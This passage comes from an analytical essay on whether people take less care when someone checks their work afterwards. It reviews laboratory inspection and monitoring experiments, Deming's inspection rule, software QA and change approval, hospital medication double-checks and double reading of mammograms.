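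First inspectors had a partner as well as a later check, which weakens the comparison. People sometimes work harder around others, an effect psychologists call social facilitation, and knowing that someone was waiting for the next folder could also have made them work harder. Either could have hidden some drop in effort caused by the later check.

First inspectors whose marks were visible also made more false alarms, 3.8 on average against 1.6 for people working alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, these inspectors may have marked doubtful spots more freely because a partner could remove the marks. A caseworker might similarly refer more doubtful claims to the supervisor, which would take more of the supervisor's time but wouldn't let more errors through.

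Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had already tested this in two experiments published in 2022. According to Cymek's summary, participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking product quality. People who checked first were as thorough as people working alone, whether or not the next person could see their verdicts. This is useful evidence because people with competing tasks have an obvious reason to neglect one that somebody else will repeat.

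In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied 29 men, mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. Each man twice examined ultrasonic images of a component from a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. Before one round he read that he was working alone, and before the other that a partner would carry out the same task after him. The men missed about one of the 37 flaws in both rounds. They measured five wrongly when told they were alone and six when told to expect a partner. Neither difference was significant.

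Bertović suggests some reasons for caution. The men may have worked the same way in both rounds, and they may have recognised the images. They took part alongside classmates or colleagues, so they may have imagined one of them as the partner and not wanted to let that person down. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than effort, and someone who finds nearly every flaw might be able to relax a little without missing more.

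An older experiment hints at the opposite result. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied how people's place in a chain of checkers affected a routine error-checking task. According to Bertović, students looked for 12 planted errors in transcripts, believing that they were working alone or with a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a student and a faculty member, who checked either before or after them. Students working alone made fewer errors than those in a chain. But this comparison, as Bertović describes it, includes students at both positions, and the drop in performance that Cymek reports from the same experiment was among students who checked after a highly reliable person. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a later check makes people careless.

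### People who check second

In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments, second checkers verified far fewer products and missed more defects than people working alone, but only when they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other work, so they weren't just dividing their time sensibly. Like the crews in the Minot incident, they trusted someone who had acted earlier.

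The effect was weaker when participants had only one task. When Cymek used mammogram-like images, second inspectors with access to their partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically clear. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. In the last quarter, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. Cymek thinks the lighter workload may explain why second inspectors relaxed less than in the 2022 experiments, but the two sets differed in other ways too.

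*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested the effect of having a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot's marks were perfect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. On average, people working after the robot found 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The difference is significant only on a test that looks for a difference in the predicted direction, which makes the evidence weaker.

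The two groups inspected about the same area in about the same time, and both said they had tried hard. If the difference in detection is real, people who followed the robot were looking without paying full attention. Measuring only time or area would not have revealed this, so the number of targets found is the most important row in the table of first inspectors above. The result is also a reason not to rely on people's reports of their own effort.

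Second checkers don't always trust the first. Bertović gave 55 people the report of a supposed earlier inspector and asked them to check it against the ultrasonic images. About half read that this inspector had long experience. The report contained 13 errors: three missed flaws, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. People who had read about the inspector's experience accepted no more of these errors than the others did, and only five participants rated the inspector's work above their own. Bertović concluded that seeing the inspector's poor work had outweighed the description of the inspector. No group worked without a predecessor, so the experiment can't show whether having one made people more or less careful.

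Supervisors could likewise adjust to the quality of caseworkers' files, so their mistaken beliefs about caseworkers should fade sooner than caseworkers' mistaken beliefs about them.

Pairs still outperformed individuals in all four of these Berlin experiments with human partners. With hidden marks, two of Cymek's inspectors together found 71% of the targets, while one person found 40%. With visible marks, pairs found 67% in the last quarter and individuals found 36%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but these were rare, at three or four in 320 images.

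A supervisor would not necessarily be as safe an addition. Cymek's second inspectors repeated the entire search and, with hidden marks, found 46% of the targets on their own. Even if the first inspector had found nothing, the pair would have done no worse than one person. The welfare office's caseworker, however, gets 98% of decisions right, and the supervisor catches only 80% of the errors. A caseworker who stopped trying could easily leave claimants worse off than they were without a supervisor. Repeating a difficult task in full protects against relaxation much more strongly than briefly reviewing finished work.

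### People who share a task

Loafing is clearest when two people are responsible for the same task at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated control room for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. One part of the design varied the instructions, so that some participants believed they alone were responsible for the monitoring and others believed the person at the next workstation was doing it too.

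People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner verified 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap tended to widen during the session, because people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners checked slightly less. Between them, the two members of a pair verified 125 different diagnoses on average, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

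Two people who each independently chose 112 diagnoses to verify would have covered about 137 between them, 25 more than one person alone. The pairs gained 13, so by this rough estimate loafing offset about half of the benefit. The sample was small, so the true offset could be 100%, which is what *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found in its later experiments.

Cymek and colleagues followed up a 2007 study by Domeinski and others, in which people with a partner also made fewer checks and were more likely to miss failures. The people working alone in that study checked so much that a pair could hardly have done better, so the study couldn't show whether a second person was worth having. In a flight simulation from 2000, pairs were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by faulty automation. But that study didn't measure how often anyone checked, so loafing is only one possible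 reason.

It is unclear why people relax when working beside a partner but not when a partner checks after them. Competing tasks don't fully explain it, because the first checkers in the 2022 experiments had those too. The lack of individual evaluation doesn't fully explain it either, because Cymek's blinded inspectors also believed that only the team's result would count.

One possible explanation is that verifying a diagnosis was optional. If a participant in the control room did nothing for five seconds, the diagnosis disappeared and the next one arrived. Cymek's inspectors had to search each image themselves to have any chance of finding a target. If this explanation is right, caseworkers would be more likely to skip optional precautions, such as rereading a letter or phoning an employer, than the steps needed to reach a decision, though none of these experiments tested that.

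In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Since everyone worked in a pair, the experiment can't show whether either arrangement was better than one person checking alone. It also can't show whether the collaborating pairs did worse because they tried less hard or because they talked each other into mistakes.

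### When being checked makes people more careful

*Check the box!*, a study of hiring with AI, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. A downstream check may make caseworkers less careful by weakening their sense of responsibility, but it may also make them more careful by making them more accountable, because somebody now sees their work.

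Several experiments suggest that accountability can prevent loafing. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had 46 people monitor an automated process while doing two other tasks. People with a partner checked the automation less than people working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. A third group had partners but knew the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it afterwards. This group checked more than the group with partners and no feedback. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reported a matching result.

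There is less evidence that a check can make people more careful than they would be without one. In the monitoring experiments, feedback restored the care that partners had lost, but didn't raise it above the level of someone working alone. The strongest sign of an increase is that Cymek's first inspectors with visible marks spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Conte and Jacobs concluded that accountability can improve accuracy and time spent on a task. They also found that other checkers can strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on their status.

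People may also work harder to make up for a partner they distrust, which psychologists call social compensation. Bertović describes a 2011 experiment by Marold in which people monitored an automated system with an imaginary partner. Those who read that the partner was motivated put in less effort than people working alone, while those who read that the partner might be slacking put in more. This fits the earlier model of the caseworker's choice, in which care depends on how many errors the caseworker expects the supervisor to catch.

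The first inspectors' performance could therefore have stayed steady because accountability offset a temptation to relax. This is plausible when the next person can see their marks, but less convincing for the blinded inspectors, whose partners couldn't judge them and who expected no individual evaluation. They had little accountability to offset any temptation to relax, although they may still have felt that the experimenter was watching.

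### From an hour in the laboratory to years of routine

Laboratory participants usually assume that somebody is watching them, so they may take more care than they would at work. *Lean back or lean in?* raises this problem. Its researchers say in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that motivation tends to fall much further during long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Their experiment lasted about 90 minutes, so it couldn't measure this decline. They recommend testing skilled workers in real workplaces.

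However, being observed can't fully explain why first inspectors stayed careful. In the same kind of laboratory, similar participants readily loaf when they share a task, and sometimes when they check second. If observation were enough to stop everyone from relaxing, these participants should have stayed careful too.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate loafing in some respects. Cymek's participants received €20 for finding letters in simulated X-rays, and their mistakes harmed no patients. A radiologist or a caseworker has more reason to care about the result. But real workers may have quotas to meet, and they have had far longer to learn which precautions they can skip.

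The greatest difference may be that first inspectors in these experiments got no feedback from the later check. Cymek did not tell the blinded inspectors how reliable their partners were, and nobody showed them the targets they had missed. They knew only that another person would search the same images. A caseworker might behave the same way in the supervisor's first week, but could trust the check much more after a year of seeing the supervisor quietly correct mistakes. Bertović's second checkers paid more attention to the work they saw than to what they read about the inspector, which suggests that experience of a check could matter more than knowing it exists.

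The gradual decay that Rasmussen described would also be hard to see in an hour. Cymek's participants sped up during the session, from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, but first inspectors sped up no more than people working alone. Participants were probably becoming both more practised and less thorough, and the two are hard to tell apart in so short a session.

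## Was Deming right that inspection weakens work at the source?

Manufacturers paid inspectors to sort finished goods for much of the twentieth century, so they have far longer experience of downstream checks than any laboratory session can give. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry after the Second World War, thought they should largely stop. He used to describe the practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape", according to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*. The third of his fourteen points for managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1982) is to "cease dependence on inspection" and build quality into the product from the start.

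Most of Deming's objections to inspection would hold even if workers took just as much care with an inspector as without one. Inspection comes too late, because the product is already good or bad by the time anyone inspects it. It costs money in wages, scrap and repairs. It also does not improve the process, so tomorrow's output will contain as many defects as today's.

Of Deming's objections to inspection, only the one about divided responsibility concerns people taking less care because someone will check after them. "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible", he wrote, a line collected in Goodreads' *Out of the Crisis Quotes*. The manufacturing writer Michel Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, explains that this dilution is one reason Deming thought repeated inspection filtered out defects poorly. The worry is mainly about inspectors who rely on one another, and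 only some of them are relying on a later check, while the person at the machine might be as careful as ever.

Taken literally, Deming's claim is too strong. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* calculates that three inspectors who each find 85% of defects will together find 99.7%, if they work independently. Each inspector's catch rate would have to fall to 47% before the three did no better than one inspector catching 85%. In the control-room experiment described earlier, people who shared the monitoring with a partner verified about a quarter fewer diagnoses. If catch rates fell by the same proportion, from 85% to 64%, three inspectors would still find 95% of defects. Two would find 87%, barely more than the 85% that one finds alone, so Deming's claim is much closer to true for a pair.

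Deming didn't think careless workers caused most defects. The Deming Institute quotes his estimate that 94% of troubles belong to the system, which is management's responsibility. A reader's summary, *Out of the Crisis by Edwards Deming* (2019), lists poor lighting, unsuitable materials and badly set machines among his examples. Workers can't overcome faults like these by taking more care. But the 94% is an estimate from experience, and if everyone on a production line takes less care because managers have put inspectors at the end of it, Deming could reasonably have called that a fault in the system too. Relaxation could therefore cause more than 6% of defects.

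Deming's distinction does matter for an office that returns errors to the people who made them. He thought supervisors too often confronted workers about a defect without first finding out whether the worker had caused it. A caseworker misled by a badly designed form will learn little from getting the file back.

### The all-or-none rule

Deming accepted inspection when it was cheaper than the alternative. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out his rule for parts arriving at a factory. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of letting a defective part through, which in a factory means taking the finished product apart and repairing it. Then:

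- if *p* is below *k*₁ / *k*₂, inspect nothing
- if *p* is above *k*₁ / *k*₂, inspect everything

If inspecting a part costs $1 and a missed defect costs $50, the threshold is a 2% defect rate. Inspecting 1,000 parts costs $1,000, and so does repairing the 20 products that a 2% defect rate would spoil. Every part is equally likely to be defective, so if one is worth inspecting, they all are, and inspecting only some of them is never the cheapest choice.

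In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05% had errors. The error rate was 0.1%, so it was cheaper to check everything.

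The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product, and that a product fails exactly when the part is defective. The choice is therefore between finding a defect early and finding it late. Someone applying the rule to benefit decisions, where the final result may go untested, would have to include the claimant's losses in *k*₂. The defect rate must also be stable, so a company that has stopped inspecting should still sample enough parts to detect changes in its supplier's process.

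Deming accepted that some work would still need inspection. Baudin mentions integrated circuits, which nobody knew how to make without producing some bad ones. This fits the television example, in which the chip maker had to test its chips but the television maker didn't need to test them again. Baudin also notes, with some surprise, that Deming counted a bank's "calculations and other paperwork" among the activities where mistakes are inevitable but intolerable. Welfare decisions seem to belong in the same group. According to Curious Cat, Deming also recognised that checking every item may be necessary where safety is at stake.

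Emmanuel Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that inspecting everything had saved money where the rule called for it. In the longer term, Deming wanted manufacturers to improve their processes until inspection became unnecessary. In several of these cases they had still not done so after a long time, and Papadakis expected them to need full inspection indefinitely.

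### If inspection raises the defect rate

The rule treats *p* as a fact about the process, but if workers take less care because someone will inspect their output, then *p* depends partly on the decision to inspect. Real inspectors also miss things. Let *p* be the defect rate without inspection, *p′* the rate once workers know about it, and *c* the inspectors' catch rate. Leaving aside the price of replacement parts, inspection then pays when:

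*p* − *p′* × (1 − *c*) > *k*₁ / *k*₂

The left-hand side is the drop in the share of items that get through with a defect. With perfect inspectors and no relaxation, the formula reduces to Deming's rule. The table uses invented defect rates and the costs of $1 and $50.

| Catch rate | Defect rate without inspection | Defect rate with inspection | Cost per item without inspection | Cost per item with inspection |
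|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 80% | 3% | 3% | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| 80% | 3% | 6% | $1.50 | $1.60 |
| 100% | 1% | 3% | $0.50 | $1.00 |

In the third row the offset is only 25%, as in the welfare office's first example, but inspection no longer pays for itself.

The last row shows how the rule could mislead a manager. With inspectors already at work, the manager measures a 3% defect rate, above the 2% threshold, and keeps them. Without the inspectors, the defect rate would be only 1% and the cost per item would be halved. The inspection appears to be necessary only because it has made the workers less careful. To check whether this has happened, the manager could suspend inspection for a few weeks and count the defects found in the final test, which should be safe as long as that test is reliable. The welfare office couldn't do this as easily, because its wrong letters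 would go to claimants.

### Shingo's checks at the source

Deming's advice to build quality in does not specify what a worker should do differently. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, developed some of the best-known methods for building it in. He wanted factories to use source inspection, which means checking for the conditions that lead to mistakes before the mistakes become defects. He also promoted *poka-yoke*, simple devices or arrangements that prevent a mistake or make it obvious at once.

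Shingo's classic example is a small switch with two springs inside. Workers sometimes forgot to insert one, and inspectors couldn't catch every faulty switch. Shingo had the workers put two springs in a dish before assembling each switch. If a spring was still in the dish afterward, they knew straight away that they had left it out.

Shingo kept checks by other people. In his "successive checks", each worker on a line examines the previous worker's output before adding to it, and sends any defect straight back. Workers could relax because someone downstream checks their work, but they find out about their mistakes within minutes, while they can still remember what they did.

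A device that makes a mistake impossible also limits the harm when people become less careful. If the welfare office's software blocks any decision where the income entered differs from the income on the payslip, a careless caseworker still can't send out a decision with that error. But the caseworker might assume that the software catches other errors too, such as a payslip that belongs to someone else. Mistake-proofing is therefore safest when people know exactly which mistakes it prevents.

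Baudin wrote in reply to a reader that the major car makers were following Deming's third point by the 1980s, and that aerospace companies did so later. They kept inspecting, but mainly to control and learn about their processes rather than to filter out bad units. Their experience supports Deming's view that inspection should improve the process. It is much weaker evidence on whether inspectors had made workers careless, because these companies redesigned their production methods at the same time.

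### Yahoo removes its testers

Software companies have tried something closer to a direct test by removing the people who check programmers' work. At Yahoo, a quality-assurance (QA) team used to test code before release. After small changes in 2013 and a larger push from mid-2014 to early 2015, engineers could no longer hand finished code to another team for checking. Perry (2015), in *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, reported that the code went live as it was and that Yahoo executives said errors had fallen. One explanation they gave, quoted in Perry's *No More QA*, was that people checking at every stage "add so much human error into the chain".

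After readers asked for evidence, Yahoo's chief architect, Amotz Maimon, said in *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two* (2016), an interview reposted on the blog software 7, that Yahoo was releasing four to five times as many updates and that the "relative number" of failures caused by updates had fallen by about 80%. He said the total had also fallen, but would not release the underlying numbers.

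The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds if it refers to failures per update, because Yahoo had also made each update smaller. Suppose a team releases 100 updates a year and 10 of them cause failures. If it splits the same code into 500 smaller updates and the same 10 faults appear, the share of updates that fail drops from 10% to 2%, an 80% fall with no improvement in the code. Yahoo's engineers were probably producing more code, which would make their record somewhat better than in this example, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

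Yahoo also replaced manual testing with automated tests, using a process that the former QA team had developed, and some of the testers became developers. Engineers still knew that tests would check their code. They may have taken more care because failures would now reach customers directly, which was part of the executives' aim, or they may have had faster and better tests. Sceptical readers suggested instead that errors had fallen because Yahoo had dismissed the people who counted them. This is unlikely for failures that shut down a service, but a faulty button might go unrecorded for months.

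The Australian fashion retailer The Iconic gave a reason much closer to upstream relaxation when it moved testing to its developers in 2017. Its head of development, Oliver Brennan, said developers were already testing their own work and that a second layer "just makes people lazy", according to Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?* Brennan had presumably watched developers work under the old arrangement, so his view is relevant, but he was defending a decision and gave no count of errors. The Iconic also let developers switch off any new feature that caused trouble, which might make them lazy too if a second layer of testing does.

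### Outside approval of software changes

Surveys cover far more companies. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has studied change advisory boards, committees outside a development team that approve its changes before release. In its 2019 survey, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a figure that Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* repeats. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says the researchers found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. DORA's guidance still rests on this survey, which predates the spread of AI-written code.

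The 2.6 figure is a poor measure of harm because DORA's definition of performance includes speed as well as stability, and waiting for a committee makes a team slower almost by definition. The same caution applies to the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used earlier DORA surveys and concluded that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage reproduced by Vinta Software. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures but not with the change fail rate, so on that last measure the boards were useless rather than harmful.

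If a board stops some bad changes and just as many still fail, developers could have relaxed enough to cancel the whole gain. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Boards may catch very little.** DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, quoted by the software vendor Kosli, found that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. This doesn't prove the boards were weak, since a good board would also approve 90% if only one change in ten was bad.
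- **Approval may make each release riskier.** Teams that have to wait for a board tend to save up changes and release them together, and DORA's data supported the idea that these larger releases fail more often. The developers could be just as careful with each line of code.
- **Failures may lead to more approval.** DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable software by adding heavier approvals. If troubled organisations are more likely to have boards, a board could prevent many failures without its organisation looking any better than the rest.

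A survey that compares organisations at one time can't separate these explanations from relaxation. Knowing how many faults developers' code contained before it reached the board would help, but a change fail rate counts only failures after release.

DORA recommends that a colleague review code during development, supported by automated tests, and this review is also a downstream check. Its evidence therefore favours a nearby reviewer who understands the code over a distant committee. A separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, although effective change management as a whole was strongly correlated with availability. Both organisations object to reviewing low-risk changes as heavily as dangerous ones. Deming's rule leads to the same advice if a company applies it separately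 to each kind of change, because a routine correction to a web page and a new payment system have very different values of *p* and *k*₂.

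## Do hospital staff rely on the next person to catch errors?

In an English hospital, a doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist reviews the prescription, and a nurse prepares the dose and gives it to the patient. For riskier drugs, a second nurse checks the dose before it is given. Up to three people can therefore catch a doctor's error, but no one comes after the nurse who gives the dose.

Some of these checks happen more reliably than others. At the two British teaching hospitals in *Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors*, a pharmacist usually visited each ward for one to three hours on weekdays, so a patient could receive a drug on a Friday night before any pharmacist saw the prescription. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public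 hospitals. All required a second checker for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. About three-quarters required one for intravenous drugs and for any medicine given to a child.

Software now does some of the checking too. Since double-checking began in the 1960s, hospitals have added other safeguards, including electronic medication systems, barcode scanning and automatic dispensing (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Two Australian studies found that electronic systems modestly reduced errors in giving drugs (*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, 2025).

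### Doctors who expect a pharmacist to look

Some junior doctors say they rely on other staff to catch their errors. *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009), part of the EQUIP project, reports interviews with British doctors in their first year after medical school about mistakes they had made. One doctor said that experienced ward staff caught errors so quickly that "you don't really worry too much about it". Another felt confident that a pharmacist would notice if a patient's regular medicine was missing from the prescription. Some kept making the same minor errors, usually because they were short of time and knew someone would correct them. Pharmacists may have encouraged this. When one doctor admitted a mix-up, a pharmacist replied that colleagues "would have picked it up anyway".

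The interviews are good evidence that some doctors expect a later check and worry less because of it. They are weaker evidence of how much less careful this makes the doctors, who also described rushed ward rounds, missing support and orders from seniors that they didn't dare question. The pharmacist made some of them safer prescribers, because they waited until they could ask the pharmacist before prescribing drugs they were unsure about.

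In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* (2023), trust in nurses to check prescriptions came up only three times as a cause of error. Junior doctors mentioned the electronic prescribing system 29 times and overwork 21 times. These counts may understate the role of trust, because it is easier to blame a computer than to admit leaving the checking to a nurse.

In EQUIP, pharmacists at 19 hospital trusts also checked 124,260 medication orders and found 8.9 errors per 100. The rate was 8.4 for first-year doctors and 10.3 for second-year doctors, and even consultants made errors. Dornan and colleagues report that pharmacists intercepted almost all of these errors before they could affect patients. But the pharmacists also did the counting, so the figures leave out any errors they missed.

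These rates can't show whether doctors would prescribe more carefully without pharmacists, because all of the doctors had pharmacists checking their work. Comparing these doctors with those in other studies wouldn't help much either. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* cites a review of junior doctors' prescribing in which error rates ranged from 2 to 514 per 1,000 items, partly because researchers defined and counted errors differently.

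A comparison within one hospital would be more informative. One doctor in the EQUIP study had worked on a ward where a dedicated pharmacist was present for about three hours a day, then moved to another ward and did not meet a pharmacist there for nearly two months. If doctors who rotate like this make fewer errors on wards that pharmacists seldom visit, that would suggest they take less care when they expect a pharmacist to check their work. Someone other than the ward pharmacists would have to count the errors on both wards and allow for differences between the patients.

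Many doctors also never heard about the mistakes that others corrected, so they could easily overrate their own work. One thought that "a lot of the errors just go, sort of, disappear somewhere". Another said that learning of a mistake changed how they prescribed afterwards, so telling doctors about their mistakes might reduce errors even if they continued to trust the pharmacist.

### Does a second nurse reduce errors on the ward?

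*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies, seven of which compared errors with and without a second checker. None measured harm to patients. Only two of the seven were of good quality. In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, a third of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't have to. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups were handling different drugs.

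In the largest trial, from 1992, three Australian wards for older patients either switched between single and double checks or double-checked throughout. The researchers counted 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with a double check and 3.0 with a single check, but they relied on charts and incident reports. Other studies have reported errors in 20% to 25% of doses, so the trial probably missed most errors. Koyama and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient because of weaknesses like these, but they did not conclude that double-checking is ineffective.

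In a later study, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and a reviewer compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses independently, each verifying the drug and dose without hearing from the other what to expect. Nurses did this for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 93% they made a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result, for example by asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?"

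Where policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 doses that did not. Nurses may have relaxed enough to cancel the benefit of the second check, but there are several other explanations for the similar rates.

Priming is one of them, because a nurse who expects to see morphine may mistake another drug for it. The study also had only 231 doses with a missing or incomplete check to compare with the rest. After adjustment for other differences, the results were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error with a double check to 21% higher odds, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

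The comparison is also a poor test of whether nurses relax when they expect a check. A nurse who prepares a dose on a ward with a double-checking policy will usually expect a colleague to check it, whether or not the colleague does. If so, the nurse would have been equally relaxed about the checked and unchecked doses, and any difference in error rates would mainly reflect how many errors the check caught. Similar error rates would then suggest that the check caught few errors, but we still wouldn't know how careful nurses would be on a ward without the policy.

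Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it. There were 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 of the rest. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. But they were also more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking, so having more time may explain some of the difference.

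Other studies suggest that many double checks are too superficial to catch much:

- In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.
- In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), 29 errors were still correctable when nurses reached the double check, and all 29 went on to reach the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising that it was wrong.

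*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no free colleague. Some also thought the check was unnecessary. The rules may also be unclear. Of the policies that Halligan and colleagues examined, 63% said that the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that each person "relies more on the other person's check than their own". That would mean both the first and the second nurse check less carefully, but it is one officer's impression.

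Comparing hospitals with different rules can also mislead. Halligan and colleagues suggest that hospitals often extend double-checking after an error, so hospitals with more checks may have had more errors to begin with. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), an Italian survey, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked everything. Yet units with no second check had only slightly higher odds than those that checked everything, a difference that could easily be chance. It seems unlikely that checking some drugs is so much worse than checking none, and the units may have differed in how willing they were to report errors.

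Removing a check should be more revealing. Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and time in hospital did not increase. The checks may have caught almost nothing, or nurses may have become more careful once they knew that nobody would check their work. To tell which, we would need to know how many errors there were before the second nurse checked each dose, when the unit still required double checks.

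### Testing the nurse who goes first

A randomised trial provides the most direct evidence of hospital staff checking less carefully when a colleague will check after them. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations in pairs. Each pair spent part of the session checking drugs singly and part making independent double checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the drugs, giving the nurses 640 opportunities to find one. They could compare how many errors nurses found when checking alone with how many they found as the first of two checkers.

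| Nurses' experience | Errors found by one nurse alone | Errors found by the first of two nurses | Errors found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | about 60% | 78% |
| Less than five years | 73% | about 58% | 67% |
| Five years or more | 63% | – | 83% |

The approximate figures are calculated from relative differences. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This presumably describes the first nurse in each pair, since the pairs found more errors in total.

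If the first nurse finds 60% of errors and the pair finds 78%, the second nurse catches about 45% of what the first one missed. If the first nurse had still found 66%, the same second check would have brought the pair to about 81%. The gain should therefore have been 15 percentage points but was 11, about a quarter less. On this rough estimate, the first nurses relaxed, but the second check was still worth having.

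Early-career nurses may have lost the whole benefit of a second checker. Pairs of these nurses found fewer errors than a single nurse did, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustment. The confidence interval runs from 14% fewer errors found to 11% more, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit or a real loss.

These results differ from Cymek's laboratory experiments, in which people who expected a second inspector searched as thoroughly as people working alone. The early-career nurses relaxed most in the trial, which counts against one possible explanation, that nurses are used to a colleague routinely checking their work while Cymek's participants were new to this. If habit explained the difference, nurses with more years of double-checking should have relaxed more. The early-career nurses may instead have trusted a colleague's judgement above their own. That would fit the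 idea that people relax more when they believe the next check is better, though the trial's published results don't include how much the nurses trusted their partners.

Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory and let nurses decide when they need one. In the trial, though, an independent second check cut the share of errors that experienced nurses missed from 37% to 18%. Westbrook responds that nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't make independent checks on a busy ward. Each set of drugs also took about five minutes longer. The case for dropping the rule therefore depends more on nurses' limited time than on the risk that they relax when a colleague is also checking, and it is much stronger against primed checks than against independent ones.

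### Two readers for one mammogram

European breast-screening programmes usually have two readers examine each mammogram. They recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel may decide, which is called arbitration. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

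A second reader does find cancers that the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms. First readers found 616 cancers, and second readers who couldn't see the first readers' decisions found another 82. The second reading also raised false recalls from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 mammograms.

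This assumes that the first readers did as well as they would have alone, but they knew that a colleague would look at the same images. If working alone would have made them careful enough to find 13% more cancers, one reader would have found as many as two did. That would be a large improvement for a trained reader, so having a second reader probably does help, but perhaps with fewer than 82 extra cancers detected.

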